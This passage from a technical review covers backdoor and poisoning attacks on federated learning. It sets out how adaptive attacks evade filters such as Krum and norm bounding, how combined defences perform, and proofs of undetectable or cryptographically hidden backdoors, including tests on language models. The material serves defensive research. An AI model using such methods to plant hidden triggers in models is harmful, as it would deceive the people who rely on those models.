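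This attacker's designers also proposed a theory of why defences fail. It classifies backdoors by deviation, the distance between a malicious update and the average update. Outlier detection and robust aggregation rules work against large deviations, because an update far from the others is easy to reject or outvote. Small deviations get past them, but a backdoor planted with only small deviations should be weak enough for the server to erase from the finished model. The server can do this by, for example, fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little longer on data the server trusts.

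Each type of defence therefore has a threshold. Suppose a filter rejects updates that deviate by more than 8 units, and fine-tuning erases backdoors from updates that deviate by less than 5. The filter rejects an update that deviates by 10, and fine-tuning erases the backdoor from one that deviates by 3. But an update that deviates by 6 or 7 gets past the filter and keeps its backdoor after fine-tuning.

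In this example, an attacker can use any deviation below 8 if the server only filters, and any deviation above 5 if it only fine-tunes. If the server does both, deviations between 5 and 8 still work. To stop them, the server has to lower the filter's threshold to 5 or strengthen fine-tuning enough to erase backdoors from deviations of up to 8. But a stricter filter will reject more honest clients with unusual data, and heavier fine-tuning can also erase useful things the model has learned.

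According to this theory, adding a second filter does little to strengthen the first, because both block large deviations and small ones still get through.

### One malicious client among twenty

The designers tested the full-information attacker on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which 1, 2, 4 or 8 were malicious. They counted a defence as defeated if the backdoor worked more than 50% of the time.

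| Defence used alone | Fewest malicious clients that defeated it |
|---|---|
| Krum | 1 |
| Norm bounding | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 |
| Median-of-means | 2 |
| FLAME | 2 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 |

Median-of-means applies the median to averages of random groups, as bucketing does. Multi-Metrics looks for outliers with several measures of distance at once.

Most of these defenses failed by a wide margin. With one malicious client, the backdoor worked 96.9% of the time against Krum, 90.5% against norm bounding and 87.5% against fine-tuning. Median-of-means kept the backdoor's success rate to 5.9% with one malicious client, but a second raised it to 99.8%. FLAME failed by a much smaller margin. With two malicious clients, the backdoor worked 55.61% of the time, so FLAME would have passed if the designers had set the threshold at 60%.

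This result doesn't contradict Krum's proof, which allows for as many as 8 malicious clients among 20. The proof concerns whether training makes progress on the main task, and training did make progress, even though Krum selected the malicious client's update in every round. When the attack used the small-pattern trigger, the resulting model classified ordinary images with 76–80% accuracy, compared with about 70–73% in tests where Krum had kept out simpler attacks.

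With eight malicious clients, the backdoor also succeeded against norm bounding at every size limit the designers tried. A very low limit delayed the backdoor but reduced the model's accuracy by up to 20%.

The designers worked out attacks on 13 defences but ran them against only seven. Only reasoning supports the claim that an adaptive attacker would beat the other six. That reasoning may well be right, but it can't show how many malicious clients an attacker would need, and experiments on the seven found that this number varies.

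### Filtering first, then cleaning

If the theory is right, a server should do much better by combining a filter with fine-tuning. The designers used fine-tuning that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, so that the model makes both large and small changes. On federated models, this ruined accuracy without removing the backdoor until they also limited the size of each training step.

The next table shows how often the backdoor worked on CIFAR-10 when its trigger was a small pattern in the image. In the combined defences, the server used the first method during training and then fine-tuned the finished model on 2,000 clean images.

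| Malicious clients | Krum alone | Fine-tuning alone | Krum and fine-tuning | Norm bounding and fine-tuning | Median-of-means and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 11.7% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| 2 of 20 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 10.9% | 40.3% | 84.7% |
| 4 of 20 | 100.0% | 91.5% | 19.1% | 67.9% | 96.7% |
| 8 of 20 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 36.3% | 84.0% | 90.8% |

Krum and fine-tuning both failed badly alone but worked well together. When the trigger was instead a faint pattern spread over the whole image, the combination kept the attack's success rate below 10% in every case. It was also undefeated on MNIST and when clients had heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data. The designers report that fine-tuning combined with FLAME or Multi-Metrics was also undefeated in every setting they tested.

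"Undefeated" means only that the backdoor worked less than half the time. With eight malicious clients, more than a third of the images with the small pattern still triggered the backdoor after Krum and fine-tuning. That rate would be far too high for a traffic-sign reader.

Norm bounding with fine-tuning failed against four malicious clients, so the choice of filter matters. This is a problem for systems that use secure aggregation, where norm bounding is one of the few filters available.

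### What the combination costs

The 2,000 clean images, 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, came from the same collection as the clients' images, so the two matched perfectly. Whoever runs a real server would have to gather and label such data, and might not know how well it matched the clients' images.

With this much data, fine-tuning lowered the Krum model's accuracy by 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points in seven of the eight cases and raised it in the other. The finished models were 70–76% accurate, compared with 82–85% for undefended models before any fine-tuning, so the whole defence lowered accuracy by roughly ten points. Much of this loss is probably due to Krum, which uses only one client's update per round. Norm bounding with fine-tuning gave about 84% accuracy but often left the backdoor in place.

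After Krum and fine-tuning on only 500 clean images, the backdoor worked at most 26.5% of the time, which is better than with 2,000. But accuracy fell to between 57% and 64%. The designers suggest that the model overfits to such a small set and overwrites much of what it had learned, including the backdoor. In a test with 100 images, the backdoor survived in one of five runs, with a success rate of 67.7%.

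More clean data also weakens the case for federated learning, because a server with enough of it could discard the clients' model and train its own. On MNIST, a model the designers trained on only the 2,400 images they used for fine-tuning was 94.7% accurate. The combined defence gave at least 97.4%, so the clients' data helped only a little. Recognising handwritten digits is an easy task, and the gap would probably be wider on a harder one.

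The server also has to decide when to stop fine-tuning, but it can't measure the backdoor's success rate because it doesn't know the trigger. With 2,000 images, accuracy and the backdoor's success rate both levelled off after about 20 passes through the data, so the server can watch accuracy and stop when it settles.

### Is the gap really closed?

Some combinations of defences withstood the attacks their designers tried. That doesn't prove that no deviation can get past them, and it is still a conjecture that a well-chosen pair eliminates the gap. Nobody has calculated the two thresholds, which presumably depend on the network, the data, the number of malicious clients and the amount of fine-tuning. A pair that closes the gap in one system might therefore not close it in another.

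The designers argue that their attacks are adaptive against the combined defence too. Their attacker uses the largest deviation the filter allows, which by their theory gives the backdoor its best chance of surviving fine-tuning. If survival doesn't depend on the size of the deviation, a different attack might do better. They also tested an existing attack designed to survive fine-tuning. With eight malicious clients, its success rate fell from 95.5% before fine-tuning to 35.7% afterwards. This is some evidence that the cleaning stage works, though the attack wasn't designed to get past a filter as well.

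Some of their results don't fit the theory neatly. They also tested simpler attacks, including model replacement, which they class as a large deviation, and Neurotoxin, which they class as a small one. Krum should therefore have stopped model replacement, and fine-tuning should have erased Neurotoxin. Instead, model replacement succeeded almost 100% of the time against Krum, while fine-tuning alone cut it to 6% or less. Neurotoxin succeeded at most 4% of the time against Krum and 99% of the time after fine-tuning alone. The combination stopped both attacks, so it is still a good defence, but the size of an update seems to be an unreliable guide to which half will stop an attack. One possible reason is that small changes add up over many rounds and leave a backdoor that is hard to erase.

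Research on conventionally trained models also casts doubt on the idea that weak backdoors are easy to remove. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) tested ordinary fine-tuning against four attacks, using different amounts of poisoned data. For three of the attacks, fine-tuning worked well when at least 10% of the training data were poisoned, but failed when the share was 5% or less. The one exception was a backdoor that hadn't worked well in the first place. This doesn't refute the theory, because the share of poisoned data isn't the same as the deviation of an update, but it does show that poisoning less data doesn't always make a backdoor easier to remove.

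A low attack success rate after cleaning may not last, either. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) further tuned models that various methods had apparently cleaned, and the backdoors were working again within a few epochs. The same tuning didn't create backdoors in models that had never had one, so the cleaned models must have kept some trace of theirs.

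This matters less if nobody trains the model again after the server cleans it. But a hospital might adapt the finished model to its own patients, or the server might resume training when new data arrive, with the attacker still among the clients. One cleaning method, fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that contained the real trigger, did have a lasting effect, but a server can't use it without knowing the trigger. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* proposes an alternative called Path-Aware Minimization, which kept attack success rates low after further tuning in its experiments on conventionally trained models.

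## Is there a limit to what any test can find?

An attack that beats one defence shows only that this defence is weak, and somebody may invent a better one. Several theorists have gone further and proved that there are backdoors no test can find, but their assumptions don't always fit federated learning.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues, who planted the backdoor for Southwest Airlines planes, also proved that under certain conditions, a network with adversarial examples has a backdoored version with only slightly different weights.

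Suppose a model reduces each picture to two features, computes the score $0.8x_1 - 0.1x_2$, and answers "truck" if the score is positive. An ordinary truck with features (1, 0) scores 0.8. An unusual plane with features (0, 1) scores −0.1, so the model correctly rejects "truck". An adversarial change to the picture that raises the plane's first feature to 0.2 raises its score to 0.06, and the model answers "truck". An attacker can get the same result without changing the picture by raising the model's second weight from −0.1 to 0.06. The plane then scores 0.06, and the ordinary truck still scores 0.8.

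The general proof does this for one layer of a network. The attacker needs new weights that give the old outputs on all ordinary data, and that give each chosen input the output its adversarial version would have produced. These requirements form a set of linear equations. If they have a solution, the smallest one satisfies

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho},$$

where $W$ and $W'$ are the old and new weights, $k$ is the number of chosen inputs, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the adversarial changes. The number $\rho$ is small if the layer barely distinguishes some data points from others. In the example $k$ and $\rho$ are both 1, so the limit is 0.2, and the actual change was 0.16. If the plane's features had been (0.995, 0.1), almost the same as the truck's, raising its score by 0.16 without affecting the truck would have required a weight change of 1.6. Unusual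 inputs are therefore easier to backdoor.

A model that nobody could backdoor in this way would therefore have to be free of adversarial examples. That is very hard to achieve, since even a strong CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a third of images under attack.

But the theorem applies only when the layer has at least as many inputs as there are data points. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the last layer of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has only 512 inputs. Backdoors presumably still work in such networks because real attackers can tolerate a few errors on ordinary data. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a client could move the global model to them without the server noticing. The converse doesn't hold either, since a robust model can still have a backdoor for green cars.

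### Why an exhaustive search can take too long

Wang and colleagues also proved that finding a backdoor is NP-hard, even for a defender who knows the right output for every input. A fast method that always worked would therefore also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

One of these problems is 3-SAT. It asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three terms joined by "or". An example with two clauses is

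$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or not } c) \text{ and } (\text{not } a \text{ or } b \text{ or } c).$$

The proof turns any such formula into a small network:

1. Each variable becomes an input $x$ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for the variable and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$ for its opposite.
2. For each clause, the network adds up the three terms and caps the total at 1.
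3. The network adds up the results for all $m$ clauses, subtracts $m-1$, and replaces a negative answer with zero.

If $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ is false, both clauses in the example equal 1 and the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only $c$ is true, the first clause equals 0 and the output is 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't create false solutions, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

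Now suppose the defender knows that the correct output is always zero. Any input that produces a different output is a backdoor and reveals a solution to the formula. A fast test for backdoors would therefore also decide 3-SAT quickly.

The proof concerns the worst case. Some networks of this kind must be hard to check, but the proof doesn't show that networks trained on photographs are among them. Programs routinely solve large 3-SAT problems that arise in practice. The defender's task is also artificial. A server that already had a correct function wouldn't need to train a model, and a test for exact agreement would count every ordinary error as a backdoor. Assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, the result rules out a method that is both fast and always correct on every network, but we can infer little from it about whether a server can find most backdoors.

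### Backdoors on rare inputs

Many tests search for a backdoor by following gradients, which works only if the gradients near the starting point give some indication of where the backdoor is. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two functions of an image whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. One always outputs zero, and the other outputs zero unless the average pixel value exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, both functions output zero and have a gradient of zero, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow.

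About half of random images exceed the threshold of 1/2 used in the published proof, so the proof is wrong that only a tiny share do. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument. The share of random $n$-pixel images above 3/4 is at most $e^{-n/8}$, which is less than $10^{-42}$ for a 784-pixel digit.

Even the repaired example doesn't show that such a backdoor is well hidden. An all-white image triggers it, and a server that can read the weights could also follow the nonzero gradient of the sum inside the ReLU.

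The attacks Wang and colleagues ran are more worrying. The researchers chose inputs that are plausible but very unlikely to appear in training or test data. Besides the Southwest planes, these included handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records, people in traditional Cretan costumes, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos. They avoided inputs that would never occur naturally because those are easier to detect.

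Ordinary testing is very unlikely to expose such a backdoor. If one input in 100,000 is of the chosen kind, a test set of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing even one, and a single extra error wouldn't stand out.

The attacker kept its updates inconspicuous by repeatedly pulling its model back to within a set distance of the global one. Carefully tuned versions of this attack, run every ten rounds, got past norm bounding, Krum, MultiKrum and a rule based on a geometric median. Adding enough noise to the global model stopped a backdoor but also lowered ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their attacks beat every possible defence.

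### Detection as a statistical guess

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether one detector could work against every attacker. In their setting, someone flips a coin. If it lands heads, a model trains on $N$ clean examples. If it lands tails, an attacker first replaces a share $\gamma$ of them with examples from another source. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and guesses how the coin landed. Its risk is the chance of a wrong guess:

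$$R = \tfrac12 \Pr[\text{flags a clean model}] + \tfrac12 \Pr[\text{misses a backdoored model}].$$

An α-error detector has a risk of at most $\alpha$ for every permitted pair of clean and poisoned sources. Random guessing gives $\alpha = 1/2$. To make detection possible, Pichler and colleagues permit only attackers whose data differ greatly from clean data. For some set of examples, the probabilities under the two sources must differ by at least $1-\beta$.

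If there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee anything better than random guessing. This is true even if the detector sees the training data and knows the clean source exactly. If the number of possible examples $|\mathcal{X}|$ is large but finite, detection requires a training set of at least roughly

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

Suppose, for instance, that there are a million possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of them and draws the entire training set from that list. The two sources are almost as different as possible, with $\beta$ only 0.001. But if the training set has ten examples, they will probably all be different, just as in clean data. The only clue would be a repeated example, which has a 4.4% chance of appearing in the poisoned set. With 100 examples, the chance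 of a repeat is about 99% in poisoned data and 0.5% in clean data, so the detector would nearly always be right.

Real data have far more possible values. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the bound is about 60 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10.

That figure counts every combination of pixel values, and nearly all of these are random noise that no camera would produce. A detector for real photographs doesn't have to work on noise. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can succeed in specific cases. They conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data.

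In the example with a million possibilities, a detector that knew the attacker's list would need to see only one training example, since a clean one would be on the list only 0.1% of the time. A small range of possible data also helps, because the detector can count how often each value occurs. With ten possible values, Pichler and colleagues' formula guarantees a risk below 10% with about 1,060 training examples if the attacker replaces half the data, or about 26,500 if the attacker replaces a tenth.

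Attackers can also benefit from knowing how a test works. Pichler and colleagues tried a detector that reduced each example to a single number and checked whether these numbers had their usual distribution. An attacker who knew the formula shifted half of 150 examples and reversed their labels without changing the numbers' distribution. The detector did not flag the poisoned data, even though it changed how a classifier divided the two classes.

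One source of outside knowledge is a pool of reference models that the tester trains. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a detector that uses such a pool, but warns that the detector doesn't suit services built on a provider's private data, because the tester can't create the pool without that data. A federated server has the same problem because it doesn't see its clients' data.

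### Must a successful attack leave evidence?

Pichler and colleagues' definition only requires the attacker's data to be different, not harmful, so their detector must catch even poisoning that doesn't help the attacker. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, instead define an attack by its effect. They prove that successful poisoning makes the poisoned data statistically dependent on the clean data, and that a reasonably fast test can detect this dependence more often than chance.

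The two results are compatible because they define an attack differently. "More often than chance" is also a weak guarantee, although the test did much better in experiments. A bigger problem for federated learning is that the test needs the dataset itself, from a source known to have been clean at some point. A server doesn't have the clients' examples, and it has no guarantee that a new client was ever honest.

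Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found another limit on attackers. If an attacker trains a model on examples with and without a trigger, and the model learns to recognise new triggers, the training procedure has worked out the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many representative, labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't use this method to teach a model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

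Kaneko tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one test, the backdoor responded if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the rule correctly 86–94% of the time, and the defender's models learned it with 85–93% accuracy. In another test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using 16 secret weights. Neither side did better than chance, even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

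This argument assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. In one test, Kaneko's defender found them by searching the backdoored model. That worked for triggers made of up to eight required strings, though it often took more examples than it would have with perfect labels. With ten strings, the defender usually failed to reconstruct the trigger within 10,000 examples. The result also concerns reconstructing a trigger, which is different from detecting that a model has one.

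For federated learning, the most important restriction is that the secret must enter the model only through the labels of poisoned data. A client that trains normally on mislabelled pictures can meet this restriction, but a client that edits its update directly does not. This supports the view that model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning, provided that a client can get a hard-to-learn rule into the global model.

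### Backdoors protected by cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a company that trains a classifier for a customer and plants a backdoor with a secret key. With the key, the company can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. They proved two results about what a customer without the key can find.

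If the customer can only run the model on chosen inputs, the company can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient test finds even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is a basic assumption in cryptography.

If the customer can also see the weights and the training data, the result covers a narrower set of models: two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features. No efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network of either kind from a clean one unless it can also solve certain mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard. The company can use exactly the training method and data the customer asked for and tamper only with the random numbers.

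The result limits what robustness tests can detect. Suppose a training method produces models without adversarial examples, and someone finds a way to plant an undetectable backdoor in them. The backdoored model would have an adversarial example close to every input, yet no efficient test could tell it from a robust model. An attack such as PGD would find no adversarial examples in either model. It would also be impossible to efficiently certify the clean models as robust, because a fast certifier that approved them but not the backdoored ones would be a test that the proof rules out.

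Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and gives its owner the advantage of being able to find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical.

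Their backdoor can also go undetected by a tester with unlimited computing power, because the clean and backdoored networks have nearly the same statistical distribution. If the first layer compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, a tester's advantage over guessing is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing a million inputs into 100 numbers would limit that advantage to about 1%. But this result requires that the first layer be random and stay fixed during training, and that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Most ordinary image classifiers don't meet these conditions.

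These proofs apply to an attacker who generates the random numbers, a job usually done by the server in federated learning. They are therefore a serious warning about dishonest servers and pretrained models from untrusted suppliers. They don't show that one client among many could plant such a backdoor through its updates. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also suggest that several parties could prevent tampering with the random numbers by generating them together, which gives a fair result if at least one party is honest.

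### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any. Their methods come with proofs, unlike fine-tuning a finished model, which applies the same idea without a guarantee.

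They explain the idea with a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at some limit, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Suppose the limit is 100 and someone has corrupted the answer to 7 + 5. The user picks a random number, such as 30, and asks for 7 + 30, which is 37, and 5 − 30, which wraps around to 75. The user then asks for 37 + 75, which wraps around to 12, the correct answer to 7 + 5. Each question is effectively random, so it will probably miss the corrupted inputs. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

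This works because addition has a structure that lets the user work out one answer from several others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for tasks in which the true labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. These results hold however malicious the model itself is. But nobody knows such a formula for labelling a photograph "bird" or "truck", and the paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

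Randomized smoothing seems to offer a similar remedy without such a formula, since it also replaces one query with many random ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that it can neutralise a backdoor if the added noise is large enough compared with the trigger. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that smoothing samples only inputs near the original, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all of them, in which case the smoothed model would reliably give the same wrong answer.

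A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and flag the inputs that trigger it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker starts with a clean function, receives a random trigger, and changes the function's output on that trigger while changing it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender then receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must determine which pair it received.

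One strategy is to relearn the function from its own answers. The defender collects the function's answers to a small random sample of inputs, uses them to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions differ from the function's actual answer, the defender flags the input. Corrupted answers are rare, so a small sample is unlikely to include any.

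With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a given type of function is, and equals the largest number of inputs that functions of that type can label in every possible way. If $d$ were a million, this condition would require the backdoor to affect far fewer than one input in a million.

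Limited computing power makes the defender's task harder. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every type of function that a program can learn efficiently. For general programs of moderate size, they proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists. The positive results also require a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could easily hide it. They therefore don't cover backdoors for Southwest planes.

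### What the server can learn during training

The cryptographic proofs compare finished models, but a federated server can also observe how the model reached its final state. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes FedMAST, which measures 22 features of each client's update and tracks how the client's behaviour changes over time. It requires a lasting pseudonym for each client but no clean data.

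A record of training can reveal tampering that would be hard to see in the final weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a malicious trainer can rebuild any network so that further gradient descent doesn't change it, which would protect a backdoor from fine-tuning. In federated learning, this protection would be noticeable because honest clients would train the model as usual and all send back updates of zero.

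Detection still has limits when the detector can observe training. If an attacker only poisons data, the client computes its update from those data and the current model. A detector with all the data could repeat that computation, so the updates would give it no new information. Pichler and colleagues' result covers detectors with access to the data, so it also covers a server that sees only the updates.

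## How well do published evaluations reflect deployed systems?

Operators depend on experiments to judge how much danger a working system is in, because proofs about worst cases don't settle that question. Some critics argue that weak tests make defences look better than they are. Others argue that the tests exaggerate the threat by giving attackers powers nobody could obtain in practice. Both criticisms have a lot of truth, and sometimes both apply to the same experiment.

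### Six weaknesses in tests of defences

Khan and colleagues found six recurring weaknesses in the 50 papers they surveyed. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each.

| Weakness | Share of papers | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on MNIST, which is very easy | About 30% | Flatters the defence |
| Giving all clients similar data | About 50% | Flatters the defence |
| Using a slow training method with one gradient per round | About 40% | Exaggerates untargeted attacks |
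| No test with very many clients | 76% | Exaggerates the threat, and hides defences that don't scale |
| Using simple attacks | About 40% | Flatters the defence |
| No separate results for individual clients | 96% | Hides harm to some clients |

Khan and colleagues then retested three defences, usually with 20% of clients malicious. With federated averaging, an attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points on MNIST, but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. A model can learn MNIST despite a lot of interference, so a good score there may have little to do with the defence.

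How researchers divide a dataset among clients also affects how realistic an evaluation is. In a grouped division, each group of clients gets extra examples of one class, but clients within a group have nearly the same mix of data. A Dirichlet division gives each client its own random mix, so some clients have far more data than others and many lack whole classes, as in real federated datasets.

Khan and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST to compare two ways of dividing data among clients, grouped and Dirichlet, with very uneven versions of both. Without an attack, the trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy with the grouped division and 86% with the Dirichlet division. One attack lowered these figures to 75% and 59%. A stronger attack, which searches in each round for the largest harmful change that will get past the trimmed mean, lowered the Dirichlet figure to 51%. The measured loss therefore ranged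 from 9 to 35 points, depending on the data division and the attack.

A single accuracy figure can also understate damage. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class but one, which left the untouched class with just over half of the remaining data. An attack then lowered overall accuracy from 68% to 48%, a smaller drop than the fall from 71% to 43% on the balanced dataset. But accuracy averaged equally across the ten classes fell from 52% to 27%. The overall figure stayed higher because the model still did fairly well on the large class.

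FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, also did best on easy data. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below the pre-attack level, but on CIFAR-10 it ended 19 points below the pre-attack level. FedRecover reduces communication by estimating most of the clients' updates and requesting only some real ones. In one test it requested 20% of the real updates and reached about 76% accuracy, while the obvious alternative of retraining from scratch with only the honest clients reached about 80% with the same amount of communication. Retraining also didn't require the server to store old updates, which took up about 200 GB for one MNIST run.

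FLDetector, the third defence, failed mainly against Khan and colleagues' adaptive attack. Like FedRecover, it suits only clients that take part repeatedly.

The slow training method distorts results in the opposite direction, making attacks look more damaging. The original FedRecover experiments on MNIST used 2,000 rounds with a single gradient from each client per round, and an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, which gave attackers far fewer rounds to interfere, and the attack lowered accuracy only to 96%.

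However, faster training may not help against backdoors. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of defences, most targeted attacks worked better when clients trained for several steps between rounds, probably because the extra steps let an attacker strengthen the hidden behaviour without reducing ordinary accuracy much.

### How many phones could an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) argued that researchers assume attackers control far too many clients. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks typically made 20–50% of clients malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. The paper put the realistic limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device.

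They argue that compromising a large share of the phones would be expensive. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and disable their protections, pay for access to a network of hacked phones, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and Android's integrity checks, and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. A team that could do all this might prefer to steal passwords or demand ransoms. An insider with access to a large share of the phones could probably control the server as well.

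These limits are expert estimates from surveys and discussions, including a Google workshop, not counts of compromised devices. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they know production systems well but also have a stake in them. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 phones, which at $25 each would cost $2.5 million, a lot for a criminal but not for a government. The paper also assumes that operators can keep out fake clients, which excludes the sybil attacks that FoolsGold addresses.

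The next table shows accuracy under plain averaging when attackers stay within these limits. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Elsewhere the paper gives different figures for FEMNIST, with losses of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning.

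Shejwalkar and colleagues are too generous, by their own standard, when they conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. They call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service, and in the table model poisoning causes a drop of 9 or 10 points on two of the three datasets.

The scoring in these tests also favours the server, because each run's score is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, including rounds before the attacker appeared. The attacker multiplies its update by an enormous number, so the model stops learning as soon as the server picks one malicious client. A real server would match the reported score only if it detected the collapse and went back to an earlier model.

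The number of clients per round matters for the same reason. The experiments drew between 25 and 50 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a round of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one of them. Large systems can draw 5,000 clients per round, which raises the chance to about 39%.

The evidence for simple defences is much better. When attackers stayed within the realistic limits, norm bounding, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean each kept the accuracy loss to one point or less, and it was usually below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran their strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. The attacks did not affect MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, and they reduced accuracy under norm bounding by less than 5%.

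Norm bounding also takes little compute, because the server measures each update only once. MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, which would take about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 clients.

Data poisoning is even easier to limit. To do noticeable damage under plain averaging, each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest client had about 20 to 50 examples. When Shejwalkar and colleagues capped each malicious dataset at 100 times the average size of an honest client's, the damage on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 was negligible. The training software on each phone could enforce such a cap, since an attacker who only poisons data doesn't control that software.

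### A test with 342,477 clients

Khan and colleagues tried an attack at a larger scale, using posts by 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each user was a client, and 50 of them trained a language model in each round. The attack did serious damage when 20% of the clients were malicious, but that share amounts to more than 60,000 devices. The damage shrank as the share fell, and below 2% the attack had no effect even on plain averaging, though Khan and colleagues give this threshold as 5% in another passage.

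This result shows that one attack fails at that scale, but it doesn't show that plain averaging is safe. If 2% of clients are malicious, about 64% of rounds with 50 clients include at least one attacker, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single attacker can make a weighted average take any value. The attack may have failed because its updates were fairly modest. The server also used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step and so may have reduced the effect of large updates.

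### Small groups and backdoors

The cost of hacking thousands of phones is irrelevant to a group of hospitals or banks, so Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that these organisations have signed contracts, that professionals maintain their software, and that any organisation that sabotaged the model would risk a lawsuit or prosecution. They add that an outsider would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout training, which is harder than breaking in briefly to steal data.

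They therefore tested only data poisoning by the organisations' own customers or patients. The poisoning had no effect with 50 organisations, even when all the malicious users belonged to a few of them and the server used plain averaging.

Contracts and professional IT staff are good reasons to expect few attacks, but they don't limit the damage if one happens. Malkani's heart disease data came from four hospitals, so a single compromised hospital would be 25% of the clients. That is the smallest share an attacker could control there, but it would be absurdly high for Gboard. A hospital could also easily send harmful updates because of a fault in its own database, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a detector can't distinguish an untargeted attack from an ordinary failure.

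A bigger gap in the argument is that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, which exclude backdoors. They acknowledge in an appendix that simply mislabelling data can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although the same method has no effect as an untargeted attack.

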